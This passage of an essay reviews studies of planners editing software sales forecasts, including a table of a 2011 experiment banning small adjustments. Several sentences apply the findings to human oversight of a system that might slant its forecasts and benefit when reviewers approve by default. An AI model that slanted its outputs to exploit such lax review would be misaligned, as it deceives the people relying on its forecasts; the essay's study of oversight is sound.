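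This weakens the usual argument for letting people edit, that they know things the system doesn't. Planners may have such knowledge and still use it badly. The gains also have to justify the planners' time, and *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that case studies often find only a small net improvement for many working hours. All of this evidence comes from software that extrapolates from past sales and has no stake in the result, so it can't be used to judge how well planners would correct a system that slanted its forecasts.

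#### Attempts to prevent bad edits

If small adjustments do harm, one remedy is to forbid them. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, tested this with 130 business students in Sydney. Each student reviewed 41 monthly forecasts, nine of them for months with a sales promotion. Some could adjust freely, some could not make small adjustments, and some received advice to adjust only for promotions.

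| What the students could do | Average size of an adjustment | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust freely | 23% | 23.4% |
| Make only large adjustments | 31% | 27.1% |
| Adjust freely, with advice | 17% | 23.4% |
| Nothing (the software's forecast stands) | none | 22.4% |

The ban on small changes made the forecasts worse. When the software blocked a small change in an ordinary month, students made a larger one 35% of the time, and 93% of those larger changes failed to improve the forecast. In months when the only information was a rumour, they made a larger change after being blocked two thirds of the time. The ban also discouraged some students from adjusting for promotions, where adjustments usually helped. Because students could only accept the figure or change it drastically, their power to edit became closer to a veto.

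Advice worked little better, because students who wanted to adjust a forecast in a month without a promotion overrode it more than 77% of the time. They also rated the system with advice as less acceptable to company forecasters than the one with the ban.

Asking people to give a reason for each adjustment seems more promising. Goodwin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Goodwin in which this requirement reduced unnecessary adjustments without discouraging useful ones. Recorded reasons would also have helped explain the retailer's figures. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. But requiring a reason for changes makes approval the easier choice, which is safer with a neutral forecast than with an agent that benefits when reviewers do nothing.

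Another remedy lets planners edit forecasts and then corrects their edits. Fildes and colleagues found in 2025 that software could improve adjusted forecasts by removing the planners' habitual bias. This makes sense if the bias comes from optimism, but at the retailer it could have removed the extra stock that planners had added on purpose.
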